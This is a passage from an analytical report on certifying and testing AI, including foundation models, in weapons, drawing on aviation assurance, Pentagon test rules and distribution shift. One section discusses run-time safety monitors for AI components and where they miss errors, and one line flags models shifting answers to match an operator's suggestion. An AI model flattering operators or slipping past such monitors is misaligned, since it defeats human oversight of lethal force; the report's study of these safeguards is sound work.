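The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the most detailed substitute. Its March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, describes "learning assurance", the planned steps developers take to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust. In the conventional V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, making the process W-shaped.

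Applicants begin by declaring the operational domain. For the network that identifies trucks, this might be desert roads in daylight, viewed by a particular camera from one to three kilometres away. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the next version of the concept paper, EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Assessors cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can check that the system produced it under the declared conditions. This works when the conditions are quantities such as distance and brightness. For a foundation model that also reads intercepted messages, engineers would have to declare a range of dialects, code words and out-of-date reports, and no instrument could detect when a message fell outside it.

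The training and test data must then cover the domain completely and represent it fairly. If five conditions matter and each has four possible values, there are 1,024 combinations, and 100 images of each would total about 102,000. A military could collect that many images, but it could not do the same for a developer's original training data for a foundation model. It could therefore apply this step only to its own additional training data and its tests.

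Generalisation means that the model performs nearly as well on new cases as on its training examples. EASA would like applicants to support this with a mathematical bound. A simple one shows the difficulty. If training could have produced any of N different networks, and used n independent examples, then with 95% confidence the true error rate exceeds the error rate on those examples by at most:

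√[(ln N + ln 20) ÷ 2n]

A small network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each could have 2 to the power of 416,000 different combinations of weights. With a million training examples, the bound allows an error rate 38 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 1.4 billion examples. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each would need more than 5 quadrillion. Mathematicians have since derived much tighter bounds, including some for language models, but these are still far too loose to support a false engagement rate of one in 20,000. In practice, developers have to measure generalisation on data they kept out of training. Even a good bound would assume that cases in the field resemble those in training.

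A robust model gives stable answers when its input changes slightly, and behaves acceptably when the input is abnormal. For example, it should not classify a farm truck as a missile launcher because of a mud stain. Testers can systematically add stains, blur and noise to images, but they can try only the disturbances they think of. The EASA research project MLEAP assessed methods for representativeness, generalisation and robustness, and its results inform the agency's rules.

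These steps would expose many bad models. A developer who had to declare the domain would notice that the training images contained no wet streets. But the process still ends with a measured error rate, so it cannot support much stronger claims than testing can. EASA accepts that applicants may be unable to open the "black box" fully, and asks them to mitigate the remaining risk.

### What the current proposals allow

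EASA responds to this weakness by keeping machine learning out of the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Under Issue 02, it will initially not accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) at levels A or B, and will accept unsupervised learning (training without labels) only at level D. It intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

In November 2025, the agency turned part of this guidance into a proposed rule, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, and leaves generative models for later. A second proposal is meant to connect the framework to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework would at first limit how critical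 an AI system's function could be, and would bar certified systems from learning in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took a stricter position, telling Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that people must remain the only decision-makers.

In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency classes language models as hybrid AI. The draft allows off-the-shelf language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be, according to mefby.

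A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing the industry's own standard since 2019, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The first edition covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and engineers may not use it for anything above level C. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in late October, with a target date of 31 December.

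| Document | Status | Techniques covered | Highest software level | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 | Published March 2024, not binding | Supervised, some unsupervised | C (D if unsupervised) | Not yet covered |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Limited at first | Left for later |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Limited | Allowed under strict limits, according to mefby |
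| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due December 2026 | Supervised, fixed after training | C | Outside the first edition |

The FAA classes a failure that kills one truck driver as Hazardous, which calls for level B software, and one that kills two or more people as Catastrophic, which calls for level A. Issue 02 and the draft ED-324 exclude machine learning from both levels. The uses closest to approval are much more modest. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names systems that warn pilots about running off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect nearby aircraft.

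One idea in Proposed Issue 03 resembles Ronald Arkin's case for robots that behave better than soldiers. Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. According to mefby, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a software level one step lower, but never where failure would be catastrophic. A supporter of autonomous weapons who used this principle would still have to meet the full requirement for any error that could kill two or more people.

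### ACAS Xu, the favourable case

Engineers can sometimes prove what a neural network will do. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes a few measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses one of five answers: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the best answers in advance and stored them in a table of about two gigabytes. The table was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together take up only a few megabytes.

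Guy Katz and colleagues examined these networks, each with five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, in *Reluplex* (2017). One property they checked was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or its weighted input, so the network behaves like a very large collection of sets of linear equations, one for each combination of active neurons. The researchers' program searched for an input that would violate this property, ruling out whole groups of combinations at a time. If it ruled them all out, the property held for every input it covered, including those nobody had tested.

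The program proved this property for every network the researchers ran it on. For some other properties it found counterexamples, which random testing could easily have missed. Some checks ran out of time.

This was possible because the networks were small and had few inputs, the table already contained good answers, and engineers could write "directly ahead and approaching" as limits on distance and angle. A colour photograph with a million pixels has three million inputs, and no set of limits on pixel values describes a truck carrying ammunition. Researchers can prove that changing each pixel in a photograph by less than a certain amount will not alter the label, but this covers only pictures almost identical to the original. A large foundation model also has millions of times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety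 Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for tasks such as collision avoidance.

A narrow defensive weapon could use a network of this size if the network worked from radar tracks instead of images. Engineers might then prove that it never recommends firing at an object that is climbing and moving away from the ship. The proof would hold only if the radar track were correct, and a network this small would not be a foundation model.

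### Run-time assurance

If engineers cannot verify a component, they can add a simpler one that can override it. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a system with a complex controller that runs most of the time, a simple backup controller, and logic that switches to the backup before the complex controller can do harm. Only the backup and the switching logic need the highest level of assurance. Engineers now call the general approach run-time assurance.

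The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, although it guards against failures by the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, without having to determine why the pilot is flying towards the ground.

This approach suits the aviation rules, which let engineers in some designs assign a lower software level to one component if an independent component at the highest level can contain its failures. Suppose a model issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. If their failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. The FAA requires a monitor's reliability to match the severity of the failure it guards against, and also tells manufacturers to assess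 unwanted activations.

In targeting, a monitor could enforce any rule that a program can check against reliable numbers or lists. It could block a weapon outside its permitted time or area, or one whose target is on a list of protected sites or has returned a friendly identification signal. It could compare a munition's blast radius with a map of nearby buildings. It could also limit how many strikes a group of weapons may carry out before someone inspects the results. If 1,000 copies of one model all failed in the same dust haze, a limit of ten strikes would prevent most of the damage, but it would also let real targets escape on other days.

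A monitor could also reject a target if nobody had recently verified the intelligence about it. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed the software's warnings. A monitor that blocked the strike would have been harder to ignore, unless they could override it just as easily.

A monitor built from simple rules could not check whether a truck is carrying ammunition, whether a man with raised arms is surrendering, or whether the expected harm to bystanders is excessive. To do so, it would have to interpret the scene about as well as the model it supervises, and engineers would then have two unverified components. A monitor can catch most errors in a system that shoots down drones over a cleared sea area, because rules about speed, height, position and identification signals would protect nearly every airliner and helicopter that strayed into the area. In a city, most possible errors concern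 who people are and what they are doing, so a weapon could attack a wedding without breaking any of the monitor's rules.

### What changes when the system is a weapon

Aviation's methods assume that nobody is trying to make the aircraft fail. Other aircraft transmit their positions and follow instructions from controllers. The FAA's circular lists turbulence, lightning, bird strikes and burst tyres among the hazards engineers should consider, and none of these occurs more often because someone has studied the aircraft's weaknesses. An appendix lists accepted probabilities for environmental conditions, which engineers can use directly in their calculations. Nobody could compile a similar table of how often an enemy will move ammunition in ambulances, because the enemy would do it more often if the weapon did not attack ambulances.

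Run-time assurance also needs a safe state to fall back on. An F-16 is usually safe once it is upright and climbing. A drone over a city has an equally simple fallback: it can hold its fire, which loses a target but harms no civilians. However, no simple monitor can detect when the drone should do this. Its designers could make holding fire the default and require a person to approve each exception, but then they would no longer be delegating the decision. Engineers can write a good monitor for a ship under attack, but the ship has no safe fallback in doubtful cases, because holding fire may kill the crew and firing may kill the passengers of an airliner.

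The process also depends on learning from accidents. When an airliner crashes, independent investigators recover the flight recorders and normally publish what they find. Regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, as they did with the 737 MAX in March 2019. The accident record is the main evidence that level A software is safe enough, and it is why the FAA keeps figures from the Concorde programme. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation officials that authorities need to know how operators will detect incidents and falling performance after deployment.

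Weapons have no comparable record. Even if a contractor completed every step of a level A process for a targeting system, nobody could yet show that the system made fewer wrongful strikes than systems developed to lower levels. Armed forces could start building that record by saving the sensor data, the prompt and the model's output for every engagement, including those in which the weapon did not fire, and giving them to investigators outside the chain of command. The US Air Force already publishes investigations of many serious crashes of its aircraft.

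## Military operational testing: evidence from realistic use

Armed forces test whether a weapon works by having ordinary troops use it against a mock enemy. These operational tests treat the weapon, its operators and their procedures as one system, so testers can learn something even about a model whose inner workings nobody understands. But realistic exercises are expensive, and no military can run enough of them to measure rare errors.

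### How an operational test works

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the main types of military test in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government run developmental tests, which give feedback on a design. Only the government runs operational tests, which evaluate whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire tests assess how well a system survives attack and how much damage its munitions do.

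Each service has its own test organisation, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the post in 1983 after a series of scandals, including M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

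Federal law describes an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions by "typical military users". It generally bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the initial operational test of a major system, unless they would have the same role in combat. In a test of a foundation model, this rule would keep the supplier's engineers from rewriting the prompt whenever the model performed poorly.

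Suppose the Army wants to test the drone that watches roads for ammunition trucks. It gives the drone to a regular unit with the usual training. A second unit plays the enemy, and may hide ammunition in farm trucks, set out decoys or jam the drone's signals. Role players drive ordinary farm trucks through the area. Instruments on every vehicle record its position, and the testers know what each one carries. The drone fires no live munitions at anyone. Its software records each shot it would have taken, and the testers work out what the shot would have hit.

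Testers choose the conditions the way statisticians design an experiment. If light, weather, distance, jamming and traffic each have two settings, there are 32 combinations. Testers can pick 16 of them so that every setting appears eight times and every pair of settings four times. This is enough to estimate the effect of each condition and of any two conditions together, if more complicated interactions are negligible. Running each of the 16 combinations four times gives 32 runs by day and 32 by night. Testers then have about an 80% chance of detecting a day-night difference of at least 0.7 standard deviations in the average distance at which the drone identifies trucks.

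The same 64 runs provide much less evidence about wrongful strikes. Even if none occurs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a wrongful strike is about 4.6%. Each run can include dozens of farm trucks, which gives more chances to observe an error, but trucks in the same run share the same weather, operators and enemy tactics, so they are not independent trials. Operational tests are therefore more useful for finding causes of failure than for showing that failures are rare.

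At the end of operational testing, the testers judge whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable. An effective system lets typical users accomplish the mission against the expected enemy. A suitable one is reliable, maintainable, safe and usable enough to keep in service. A survivable one can avoid or withstand attack, including attacks on its software. None of these criteria specifically covers harm to civilians. A drone that found nearly every ammunition truck could be judged effective even if it also struck farm trucks, unless the mission's definition of success counted those strikes against it.

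### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system was involved in three incidents with friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, it shot down a British Tornado. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked onto the aircraft and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The battery's crew survived. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

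A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles covered many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria. Its identification transponder was probably not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

In its 2005 summary report, the Defense Science Board considered Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. It also found that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that batteries received too little information from other sensors, and that the mostly automatic operating procedure suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war that took place. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 sorties for every missile.

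The board reasoned that with about 60 Patriot units in the region, batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. If there were two million such opportunities, two aircraft shot down would be a failure rate of one in a million. Testers would need about three million failure-free trials to rule out a rate that high, more than any exercise could provide.

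Training exercises had nevertheless revealed the cause. The board noted that the identification equipment had also performed badly in many of them, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The military did not need an exact failure rate to see that the problem was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Testers of a foundation model should investigate every unexplained misidentification, even when the overall score is good, and an official outside the programme should be able to block fielding until the cause is fixed.

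### What Directive 3000.09 requires of tests and reviews

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic developmental and operational tests of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Decoys, jamming and other enemy actions count as possible causes of failure, so a contractor can't excuse a wrongful strike by blaming the enemy. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated.

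Weapons that need senior review must have approval from three officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

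| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations of the system, its interfaces and training confirm this |
| Limits and non-targets | The weapon will keep to its intended time and area, and its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
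| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | The safeguards are in place, and a monitoring programme watches for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | The tests assess performance in those conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
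| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Risk to non-targets is a separate item only in the earlier review, when there is a design but no finished weapon to measure. Before fielding, officials must check that the tests match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. They do not have to see a false engagement rate, although they can ask for one.

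After the initial operational test, testing must confirm that further changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes this requirement in terms of operating states, such as searching, tracking or firing, and a matrix of the ways the system can move between them. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. Engineers can list the states of the software around a foundation model, but retraining can change how the model identifies trucks without adding states or altering the matrix. A programme that looked only for new states could miss the most important change. The requirement for quick reprogramming also conflicts with thorough retesting, because a military that corrects a model's mistake overnight has time for only some of the tests.

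The exemptions from senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases, supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, and non-lethal weapons that act on equipment without physical force, such as jammers. Exempt weapons must still be tested, and so must weapons that skip the review under the urgent-need waiver. A commander who needed an autonomous weapon within weeks could lawfully skip the review, but the programme would then have less time to test the weapon, and no panel of senior officials would check the results.

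### The testing manual and its gap

The directive leaves the details of testing to other documents. The most relevant is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024 and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It starts with the data, which programmes must divide into four sets:

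- Developers use the training set to adjust the model, and nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance.
- They use the validation set, which comes from the same population, to follow the model's progress and tune the training process.
- Developers and testers share the test set, which they use to assess the finished model's capabilities and limits.
- Testers keep the independent test set from the developers. It must have no examples in common with the other three, must represent real operations, and must include conditions that the training data did not cover.

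Testers can compare files to check whether test pictures overlap with the 100,000 labelled pictures of vehicles used to train a classifier, but for a foundation model they would need to search the supplier's training data. Under the manual, testers should seek access to training data, model weights and training methods through the purchase contract, but a commercial supplier may regard all three as trade secrets. Using new pictures from a military range would avoid most of the problem, provided the testers never ran them through a service that let the supplier keep them.

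The manual also requires testers to define when a test is adequate, and suggests two types of measure. One compares the test data with the training data, to show how much of the test is new to the model. The other compares the test data with the operational environment, to show which combinations of features are missing. If light, weather, terrain and vehicle type each have three possible values, there are 54 possible pairs of values, such as rain with darkness. Test data that include 50 of these pairs have 93% coverage. This figure does not measure how common or dangerous the four missing pairs are, and the manual does not specify how much coverage is enough.

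Testers must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it. They measure whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, notice when it leaves its expected range of performance, and react in time to prevent harm. For a weapon that needs no approval to fire, the relevant user is the supervisor who can stop an engagement. If a drone takes 20 seconds from selecting a truck to releasing a munition, testers could have it select the wrong truck without warning the supervisor, then record how often the supervisor intervenes in time. If the unit will have one supervisor watching ten drones, testers should repeat the test under those conditions.

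After a system is fielded, the test organisations must support monitoring and enable "timely detection of data drift", or changes over time in the data the system receives. They must also support automatic alerts and a way to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. If the system uses a foundation model that runs on a supplier's servers, the military would need a contract that stops the supplier from retiring the earlier version.

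These would be sensible rules for testing a foundation model, but the manual "does not apply to" generative AI, which includes language models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use in the later training of foundation models, so most current models fall under both exclusions. The Department of Defense planned to update the manual when test procedures for these techniques mature. The manual still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, a well-known fault of generative models.

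Because of the exclusion, the Pentagon's main manual on operational testing of AI sets no binding procedure for a weapon that uses a foundation model. Directive 3000.09 still applies, so the weapon must be tested. Testers could use the manual's methods voluntarily, but a programme manager who refused to set aside independent test data would not be breaking the manual's rules.

No public amendment appears to have closed this gap. In 2025 the Pentagon's developmental test office published two guidebooks, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The second covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their involvement. Both concern developmental rather than operational tests, and GAO points out that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally optional.

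The same office's undated web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says that formally approved policy for developmental testing of AI "is not yet available". It notes that good results at a few test points do not guarantee similar performance between them, a problem avionics engineers also face with neural networks. The office therefore expects testing to continue after fielding.

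Besides freezing the prompt and connected software, a manual for generative models would need other rules that classifiers do not require. Testers would have to repeat cases, because many foundation models can give different answers to the same input. If a model misjudges a particular truck one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, while 30 runs have a 96% chance. Several experts would have to independently score written assessments, such as an estimate of who is near the target, because there is no list of correct labels. Testers would also need to check whether the model changes its answer when an operator suggests the one they want.

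### Fewer people to oversee the tests

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. The order reduced the office's staff from 94 to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). It also eliminated most of the office's 100 to 200 contract staff, and Hegseth expected the changes to save about $300 million a year (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, 2025).

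GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June briefing for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts. Authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, a larger drop than in the staff count because some of the 126 were vacant. The office oversaw 173 weapons programmes, down from 265. The remaining staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months they could not access the central store of test data, which a contractor managed. GAO concluded that the cuts increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Senator Warren and other members of Congress quoted the findings in an August letter urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

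The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, but the figures they quote come from GAO and are consistent with the published order. The figures do not show that a defective weapon has reached the troops, and the services still have their own organisations to conduct the tests. The cuts mainly reduce independent checking by an office that does not depend on the programmes it evaluates and can report problems to Congress.

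That loss matters more for AI than for most weapons, because the office would have to write the missing procedures for generative models while keeping up with its existing work. Many AI weapons may also avoid its scrutiny through the "middle tier", a faster Pentagon purchasing route for prototypes and rapid fielding. According to Senator Warren's office, the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route in February 2026. GAO raised concerns that the services might be using the route to avoid operational tests, and suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of these programmes explicitly.

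By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. These reports were one of the few ways the public could learn that a weapon had done badly in realistic tests.

### Ten AI projects

GAO has also studied how the Pentagon manages AI projects. For *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, it surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agents.

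EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Four reported that none of the project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which call for testing and monitoring. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not. This last result is hard to interpret because a team that found no risks may have a safe system or may not have looked carefully.

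The review's director told NPR that all ten had taken at least one step to set up governance and that some projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The principles come from a memorandum and are not binding instructions.

GAO warned that the sample cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. The survey also dates from summer 2025, and GAO asked officials about their procedures without testing any system. Still, three officials responsible for military AI could not say whether anyone would monitor it, which is worrying because both Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 rely on monitoring to catch what tests miss.

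The survey's evidence about staffing does not depend on the sample. The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, and its officials thought further hiring was unlikely during a reorganisation. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because of competing work on a generative AI toolkit. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs, but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to NPR.

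### The case that delay is the greater risk

In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The argument has some force. In 2025 GAO found that major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. A foundation model can be out of date within months, so a long test may produce results only for an outdated model. Troops who lack a defence against drones may also die while officials wait for those results.

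Whether delaying a weapon for testing saves more lives than it loses depends on the weapon. Suppose a system that shoots down drones over a cleared sea area would save two sailors a month, and a full test would take six months. Waiting for the test would mean 12 more deaths. If there is a 5% chance that the system has a fault that would destroy an airliner with 200 people on board, and the test would reveal it, testing saves ten lives on average. A shorter test or early use under close supervision might then be better. If the chance is 10%, the full test saves 20 lives on average, which is more than the 12 lost by waiting. For a system that chooses people to attack in a city, serious faults are more likely and harder to notice in use, so the case for waiting is stronger.

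GAO's findings also cast doubt on the idea that testing causes most of the delay. In GAO's view, tests usually reveal that the original plans were too optimistic, though programme managers often blame the problems discovered during tests. GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in short cycles, using digital models of the system and collecting feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon's policies for its largest categories of weapons spending mostly lacked these practices. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, the department had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

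In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, streamline test requirements and reduce oversight of testing. Better facilities could make tests faster and more informative. The Army already simulates its vehicle ranges, which lets testers run far more trials and vary the weather. Less oversight would also save time, but programmes could then more easily field weapons despite poor results.

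### The HALO Act and Britain's rules

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, is a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its two senior reviews. It would require testing with a realistic civilian presence, which the directive does not mention. It would also require records of target selection detailed enough for later review, and a central record of incidents and failures, kept in the operational test office. Unmanned weapons that lost contact with their operators would be barred from selecting new targets on their own.

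Under the bill, a supervised weapon that protects a ship or base would normally be exempt from senior review, as it is now. But if its engagement zone included a densely populated area, officials would have to certify that it can effectively distinguish military targets from civilians. Some purely defensive systems would be exempt from the bill's design and review rules if there were no time for a person to authorise each shot and no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury. The testing requirements would still apply to them.

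Within 180 days of the law taking effect, the Secretary of Defense would have to review every covered system already in use and immediately stop using any that he could not attest was compliant. That is a much stronger penalty than anything in the directive. Before fielding a system, officials would verify that its outcomes are "sufficiently accurate", but this standard is vague because the bill does not specify an error rate. Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

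In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies to AI across the ministry, not only in weapons. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include foundation models, so it avoids the gap in the American manual. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must plan for testing throughout a system's life and assess a project's ethical risks, with the most serious cases going to senior officials or ministers. A separate policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

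The British rules on testing contain nothing as detailed as the American manual's four data sets, and Britain has no equivalent of a test director who reports directly to the legislature. But British safety rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A team that wanted to use a foundation model would therefore have to explain why its test results support the intended use.

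## Distribution shift: when the battlefield differs from the test

A test result supports an intended use only to the extent that the test resembled that use. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in operation. Wars constantly produce such differences, so a model can fail in the field even after proper testing.

### Changed inputs, proportions and meaning

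Suppose the drone that watches a road for ammunition trucks has passed its tests. Then smoke drifts across the road, snow covers it, or engineers replace the camera with one that records heat. Ammunition trucks are still targets and farm trucks still are not, but both look different from those in the test, so the model may confuse them more often. Statisticians call this change in the inputs covariate shift.

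The proportion of military to civilian trucks can also change. Suppose half the trucks in the training data were military, but refugees now fill the road and only one truck in 200 is military. Even if each kind of truck looks the same as before, precision falls and the model's confidence scores become misleading. In the training data, a score of 95% meant odds of 19 to 1 that a truck was military. With one military truck for every 199 others, the correct odds for the same picture are 19 to 199, or a probability of about 9%. A weapon that fires at 95% confidence could therefore attack trucks that are about ten times more likely to be civilian than military.

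Finally, the same image can come to mean something different. If an armed group starts carrying weapons in ambulances, some ambulances may lose their legal protection, normally only after a warning, but still look exactly like the others. A military site can also become civilian. If the press accounts of Minab are correct, the targeting records still described a school as part of a naval base.

### Reweighting a test result

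Suppose a model is 99% accurate in clear conditions and 80% accurate in smoke. Smoke appears in 10% of the test pictures but in 60% of the pictures from a battle. The overall accuracy is:

Test: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%

Battle: 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 80% = 87.6%

The model makes 29 errors per 1,000 pictures in the test and 124 in the battle, although its parameters and its accuracy on smoky and clear pictures haven't changed. Testers who know that smoke will appear in 60% of battle pictures, compared with 10% of test pictures, can predict the battle error rate from the test results. They weight each smoky test picture by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 and each clear one by 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44, as in importance sampling.

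The correction is valid only if the right answer for a given picture is the same in the test and on the battlefield. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* includes this assumption in the definition of the problem. The smoke must also be of the same kind, since results with smoke grenades may not apply to a burning fuel depot.

Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. If only 100 of the test's 1,000 independent pictures showed smoke, the 95% margin of error grows from about one percentage point for the test to nearly five for the battle prediction.

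The method fails for any condition that testers never sampled, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose it snows during 30% of the battle and the model is 97.1% accurate the rest of the time. If the test contained no snow, the overall accuracy could be anything from 68% to 98%, and testing on more pictures without snow would not narrow that range.

### A bound on error in new conditions

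Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting will do well in another. For a yes-or-no classification, their result has this form:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, εₛ is its error rate in the test conditions S, and εₜ is its error rate in the field conditions T. The other two terms depend on the class of models that h comes from, such as all networks with the same design. Two models in the class may disagree about pictures more or less often in the field than in the test, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference in their disagreement rate for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and field error that any single model in the class can achieve.

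The proof compares h with the best model, the one that achieves this lowest total. The rate at which the two disagree in the test is at most the sum of their test error rates, and their disagreement rate in the field is at most ½ d(S, T) higher. Whenever h is wrong in the field, either it disagrees with the best model or the best model is wrong too. The field error rate of h is therefore at most the field disagreement rate plus the best model's field error rate, which gives the bound.

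In the smoke example, a large class would contain two models that agree on every clear picture and disagree on every smoky one. They disagree on 10% of pictures in the test and 60% in the battle, so ½ d(S, T) is 50 percentage points. The bound on the error rate is therefore 52.9% plus λ, while the true rate is 12.4%. The bound is correct but far too loose to certify a weapon, and the problem is worse for a foundation model because it belongs to an enormous class.

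The bound is more useful for showing what evidence is missing. Testers can estimate d from unlabelled pictures of the battlefield, but they cannot estimate λ without knowing the right answers there. If the meaning of a picture changes, λ can be large, because no model can classify that picture correctly both before and after the change. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for covariate shift and for a change in the right answers ("posterior drift").

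### What happened to military target recognition

In December 2021, Defense One reported a clear case of distribution shift in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

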